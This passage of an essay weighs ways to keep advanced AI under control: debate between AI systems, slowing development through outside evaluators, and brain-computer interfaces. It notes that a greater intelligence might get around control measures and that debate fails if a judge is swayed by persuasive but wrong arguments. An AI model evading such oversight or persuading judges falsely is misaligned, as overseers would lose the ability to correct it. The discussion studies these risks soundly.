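In the "Peril" chapter of his 2024 book, Kurzweil adds technical methods for keeping AI under control. He was less hopeful in 2005, when he thought a greater intelligence would always get around such measures. One method is debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's arguments so that a person can judge questions too difficult to assess alone. Debate could work if flaws are easier to recognise than to find, as they often are in mathematics. It would fail if both systems missed the same flaw, or if the judge preferred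 the more persuasive argument to the correct one. Debate does not need an interface, so unlike the merger, it could help before one exists.

### Slowing AI or hastening the interface

Kurzweil's defenders could accept all this and propose to close the gap by delaying AI or speeding up work on the interface. Some industry leaders now want a slower pace. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing is needed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

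On Kurzweil's dates, developers would have to delay human-level AI by six years to wait for an interface in 2035, and by 16 years to wait for the larger neocortex. Admitting outside evaluators is a much smaller step. But even a delay too short for the interface to arrive first could be useful, because it would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. To show why they need that time, Russell imagines an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. People wouldn't wait until 2068 to start preparing, because they couldn't know in advance how long the preparations would take.

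Vinge argued that slowing down would not work because every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Kurzweil agrees, and says that people would have to repeal capitalism to stop the development of intelligent machines. Both are right about the pressure to continue, but they were writing about stopping progress altogether, and delaying it would require much less. Joy also worried about technologies that small groups could develop without large facilities, but training the most capable AI models currently takes enormous data centres, which are much easier to find and monitor, though a finished model is easy to copy.

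Speeding up development of the interface looks less promising. More money could pay for better electrodes and more trials, but researchers would still have to wait ten years to see how ten years of use affects a patient's brain. Some of the research would also help to build independent machines, since Kurzweil expects that to be the most common use of what scientists learn about the brain. And an interface that arrived in time would protect people only if it let them restrain the machines, which a faster connection does not do by itself.

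Russell questions whether people should want this kind of protection. In *Human Compatible* he remarks that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. The objection is to treating the interface as a safety measure, because anyone who preferred an unaltered brain would have to give it up because of a machine that other people had chosen to build. It does not apply to implants for people who are paralysed, or to enhancement for anyone who wants it.
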